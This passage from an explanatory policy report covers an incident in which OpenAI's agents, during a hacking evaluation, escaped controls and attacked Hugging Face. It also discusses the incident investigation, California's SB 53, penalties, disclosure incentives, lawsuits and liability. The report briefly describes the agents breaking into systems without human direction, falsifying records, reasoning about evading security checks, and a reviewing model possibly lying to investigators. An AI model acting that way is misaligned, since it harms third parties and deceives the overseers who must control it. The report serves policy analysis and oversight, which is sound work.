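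### The dispute over the investigation's limits

OpenAI set the investigation's date range, 26 June to 13 July. Those 18 days are about a fifth of the 92 days between the first unexpected file and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nearly all the records the investigators read came from the last seven days of the range.

They agreed to answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behavior or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The 27 June alert fell within the agreed dates, but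 the agreement excluded OpenAI's handling of it.

Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who criticized Anthropic's letter to Congress, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". To him, it was still unclear what the company knew and when.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The known redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the prototype. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. Even an unredacted report would not have answered Calvin's question, because the investigators had agreed not to ask it.

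Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their conclusions. They couldn't run the prototype because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. A model from another developer could have checked a sample, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's model access to its prototype's reasoning.

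They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They still stand by their main claims and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them far more evidence than it had planned to, which makes the exercise a good precedent for studying AI agents. But it is a poor precedent for studying a company, because a company that chooses the questions can leave out the ones about its own decisions.

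### Whether California's law required a report

Arnold and Llerena applied SB 53 to the attack in July, before either report came out. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. That left only the category for models that deceive their developer, which has three parts.

**Deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions but the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide it. The August findings strengthen the case, because they show that agents falsified some of their records and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's. OpenAI could still reply that the agents falsified records to fool a scorer that didn't exist.

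**Outside a test designed to elicit the behavior.** Arnold and Llerena consider this part arguably met as well. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills against assigned targets, and presumably didn't intend its agents to deceive it or attack a real company. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests meant to elicit the deceptive behavior itself.

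**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest part to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties the law addresses. Arnold and Llerena add that most improvements in AI make serious accidents more possible, so an impressive feat of hacking may not be enough. But OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" about agents that take dangerous actions without human direction, and a regulator who wanted a report could have cited that description.

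California's officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, 16 days before the public learned about the falsified records, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this attack fell below the threshold. Few people would want the state to hear about a stolen laptop at an AI company, but an attack that AI agents carried out on another company without human direction is much closer to what the law is about.

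California wouldn't have learned much from a report in any case. If OpenAI had discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August to send the four required items. Its public announcement on 21 July already contained more than those items.

An earlier report could have helped officials more. Suppose the law had required developers to report within 72 hours when agents broke into internal systems during a test. Counting from the 27 June alert, California would have heard by 30 June, 11 days before the attack. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, while the attack was under way. The office couldn't have inspected OpenAI's systems, but it could have asked why the test was still running.

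OpenAI did tell some authorities voluntarily. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies. The content of those conversations isn't public.

### What each route revealed

The table counts days from 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended.

| Route | What it revealed | To whom | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
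| Hugging Face's announcement | An AI agent had broken in | The public | 3 |
| OpenAI's call to Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | The victim | 7 |
| OpenAI's first announcement | The models involved and a preliminary motive | The public | 8 |
| OpenAI's contact with authorities | Not public | Law enforcement and other government bodies | — |
| Hugging Face's technical account | What the agents did on its servers | The public | 16 |
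| METR and Redwood's first draft | Early findings, from incomplete records | OpenAI | 19 |
| OpenAI's conference talk | The message board and its origins in May | The public | 23 |
| OpenAI's technical report | Missed warnings, the attack on its own systems, its response | The public | 44 |
| METR and Redwood's report | The number of agents, their motives, the falsified records | The public | 44 |
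| Report to California under SB 53 | Nothing; officials said the attack fell below the threshold | — | — |

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning, although none of the three arrangements would have required it to. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, or one that preferred to keep quiet, OpenAI might still have discovered the intrusion through its own alert on 19 July. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have published anything.

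### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend its AI law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls. Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

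Calvin welcomed the request, partly because many policymakers still find it strange that a model can be dangerous before its release. Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argues that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the rules may be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar argument about costs when it lobbied for fewer state requirements in 2025. For now the danger to small companies looks limited, because SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with enormous amounts of computing power.

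The proposed definition clearly fits the attack on Hugging Face. It fits the break-in of 26 June less well, because the agents were then compromising OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's request for stronger internal protections might cover the break-in, depending on the wording. Monitoring alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on duty let the test continue.

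## Penalties for failing a check or withholding a report

According to California officials, OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face to the state. If it had been required to report the attack and failed to, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would have been $1 million. Some other schemes have no penalty, while the European Union can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### Who can act on a bad result

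Under the Accord, only the company's own board can act on a bad audit, and a signatory that never hires an auditor faces no penalty.

An outside evaluator can publish a bad result, if its contract allows, or withdraw from the evaluation. Publication may drive away the company's customers. Withdrawal is a weaker threat because it doesn't stop a release.

California will be able to punish an auditor by ending its designation as an IVO, under procedures due by 1 January 2028. The state must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. But SB 813 doesn't stop an auditor from selling audits without the designation.

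Under the text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". If a hospital sued Larch, the invented developer, Larch could tell the jury that its model had passed an audit. The hospital could reply that the auditor had spent three weeks on the model and never seen the version that caused the damage.

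SB 53 penalizes four failings: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's framework, not reporting an incident, and not following the framework. According to AGORA's copy, the penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to report them.

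New York's RAISE Act penalizes the same four failings, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's text. The Illinois General Assembly set the same maximums in SB 315 and added a fifth failing, not having the yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues guess that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer could be fined less for skipping its first audit than it would pay for a thorough one. But a compliance audit might well cost less, and skipping it would be a violation that anyone could see.

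Both states also bar large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a statement that names their owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the penalty for operating without filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

Legislators originally proposed larger penalties. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis from the state legislature. New York's maximums were also ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until an amendment reduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

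The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so when a provider deliberately or negligently breaches the Act, gives it misleading information, or refuses it access to a model. It can also call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. The three American laws give officials no such power.

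| Scheme | Who can act | What they can do | Largest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company's own board | Press managers to fix the problem | None |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluator | Publish, if the contract allows, or withdraw | Damage to the company's reputation |
| California: SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Suspend or end an IVO's designation | None for developers |
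| California: SB 53 | Attorney general | Sue for a civil penalty | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general | Sue for a civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois: SB 315, from 2027 | Attorney general | Sue for a civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fine the company; call for a model's withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
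| US–China channel | The other government | Protest | None agreed |

A company with an annual turnover of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes and 3% of its turnover about every 11 days.

### When it pays to report

Suppose Larch has that $40 billion turnover and discovers an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it now would cost C, mostly in lost customers and a delayed product. If Larch says nothing, there is a chance p that someone finds out. Larch would then pay a fine F and suffer a further loss L, from customers who leave, lawsuits and so on. Silence therefore costs p(F + L) on average, and Larch gains by reporting when

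C < p(F + L).

The table shows how likely discovery must be before reporting becomes the cheaper choice. C is $50 million in every row except the last, where it is $5 million.

| Cost of reporting (C) | Fine (F) | Further loss (L) | Reporting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | None | Never |
| $50 million | $7 million (one violation in each of the three states, for a repeat offender) | None | Never |
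| $50 million | $120 million (a tenth of the European maximum) | None | 42% |
| $50 million | $1.2 billion (the European maximum) | None | 4% |
| $50 million | $1 million | $200 million | 25% |
| $5 million | $1 million | $200 million | 2.5% |

If Larch cares only about fines, a single $1 million penalty isn't enough to make it report, even if it is certain to be caught. The $30 million that New York once proposed for repeat violations wouldn't be enough either. For fines to change Larch's decision, California's attorney general would have to prove more than 50 separate violations and win the maximum for each.

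In the row with a $200 million further loss, that loss affects the threshold far more than the fine does. Removing the fine would raise the threshold by only about a tenth of a percentage point. American penalties may still matter because a lawsuit by a state attorney general would make the news and increase L.

Reducing C, the cost of reporting, can help as much as increasing the fine. If the state kept Larch's report confidential and this cut C to $5 million, a 2.5% chance of discovery would be enough. This is a good argument for confidential reports, although they would not inform the public about the incident.

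Nobody knows p, because no one can count the incidents that stayed hidden. Outsiders do find out about some incidents. Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself, and Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

The model also assumes that Larch knows about the incident and knows that the law covers it. A large fine for silence does nothing about incidents that a company fails to notice, and might discourage it from looking for them. The model leaves out delay too, although a few months of silence might let Larch fix the flaw or finish raising money before anyone heard about the incident.

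Companies also don't make these decisions by formula. An executive may worry more about her job than the company's profits, or report an incident because she thinks it is right. Larch's calculation includes harm to other people only if someone can make Larch pay for it. One discovered cover-up will lead investigators to look for others, so a company that hides ten incidents takes more risk than ten separate calculations would suggest.

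### How a promise becomes enforceable

Laws against deceptive statements can give a voluntary promise legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deception by American businesses, usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order that carries penalties if broken. Facebook, for example, told users that they could control who saw their information. The FTC charged in 2011 that this was deceptive. Facebook accepted an order the next year, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

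The same approach could apply to the Accord, which has no penalty of its own. A signatory could face a deception case if it told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had. A vaguer claim, such as "we take safety seriously", is much safer for a company because it is hard to prove false and courts often dismiss such language as ordinary sales talk.

SB 53 offers a more direct route, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which must describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a "self-described policy commitment", since California doesn't require anyone to hire an assessor. But if Larch's framework says that outsiders will test every model before release, and Larch skips the test, the attorney general can sue.

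The first public dispute about this rule began five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI hadn't put in place the safeguards the framework requires at that level to keep a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

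Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, although the company admits it has no definitive way to measure it.

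The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out this autonomy, given how well its previous model had done on tests of independent work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

The Midas Project's last point is strong, because a framework won't restrain a company much if the company can settle its meaning in the same document that announces a release. But a court might accept OpenAI's reading, and SB 53 exempts statements about compliance that are reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the complaint has led to no publicly known penalty. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

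### Why companies may promise less

The dispute also gives other companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Suppose Larch promises to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. If an engineer lets one such test continue, Larch has broken the law. If Larch promises only to "consider appropriate measures", catching it breaking that promise is almost impossible. A lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise, and outsiders would learn much less from it.

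Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor. He said a company can adopt any safety plan it chooses and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

A company can also keep its more ambitious safety commitments out of its legally binding framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This may be a sensible way to try out new commitments without risking a lawsuit over each one, but it makes the more ambitious policy harder to enforce. California's ban on misleading statements about risk management still applies to both documents.

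There is little evidence so far that the law has made companies promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but it cited competition as the reason. New York's law may also limit vagueness somewhat, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, while California's only requires a description of how the company "approaches" it.

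### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California's most serious action against an AI company so far didn't depend on a reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

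CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

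OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has been open about its efforts to understand and fix it. The claim is about OpenAI's own assurances, so it isn't much of a defence that other companies have the same problem. Their having it does raise the question of whether California will treat Anthropic's and Meta's incidents the same way.

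These older laws can lead to larger sanctions than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but the penalties can add up, and a court can order a company to change its conduct. In a nuisance case, a court can also make the defendant pay to remove the danger. Three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint in homes. An AI company's testing practices are a much less familiar kind of nuisance, so Bonta may have trouble persuading a court that they qualify.

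The suit may also affect what companies are willing to say. Bonta's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models that it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In August, OpenAI had published an account of several missed warnings. Another company's lawyers might conclude that candid warnings and detailed reports would help anyone who later sues the company. That would mean a higher C in the model above.

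An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Some members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI about the attack, but Mission Local reports that they have had little success.

In Europe, an investigation would normally begin with a request for documents. A company that gives incomplete answers risks a fine even if its model turns out to be safe. Companies therefore have a reason to answer truthfully before anyone has proved that they broke a safety rule.

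### Whether liability and competition are enough

Bonta's suit supports the view that AI companies are already subject to ordinary law. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argues that long-standing rules such as product liability and tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, apply to how these companies develop their technology. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Of course the government should regulate AI* quotes her with approval. It also quotes the law professor Zephyr Teachout, who says that OpenAI's claim not to have intended the break-ins shouldn't end the matter.

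Someone who distrusts regulators could go further and argue that these laws and competition are enough. Damages grow with the harm, unlike a $1 million penalty. A company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and it probably knows more about that than an official does. Careless companies would also pay more for insurance and lose customers to careful ones. The state AI laws don't replace existing remedies. New York and Illinois bar private suits for violations of their AI laws, but a victim can still sue for negligence.

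Liability works best for moderate harms with a known cause. If one of Larch's agents shuts down a hospital's computers for two days, the hospital knows it has suffered a loss, and Larch can afford to pay. Liability works less well if the hospital never learns whose agent it was. It therefore depends on somebody disclosing the incident, and a company that fears a large judgment has one more reason not to disclose it.

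The most important objection is that damages are too weak a deterrent when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose Larch is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But Larch's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $300 million a year would be well worth buying for society but a bad deal for Larch. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

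Competition doesn't fix this, since a rival that skips the safeguard can charge less, and most people at risk may not be customers of either company. Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers can cover. American nuclear operators, for instance, must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together cover roughly $16 billion per accident, less than 2% of the trillion dollars in the example. To prevent the rest, someone must be able to act before the accident, as the European Commission can by calling for a model's withdrawal.
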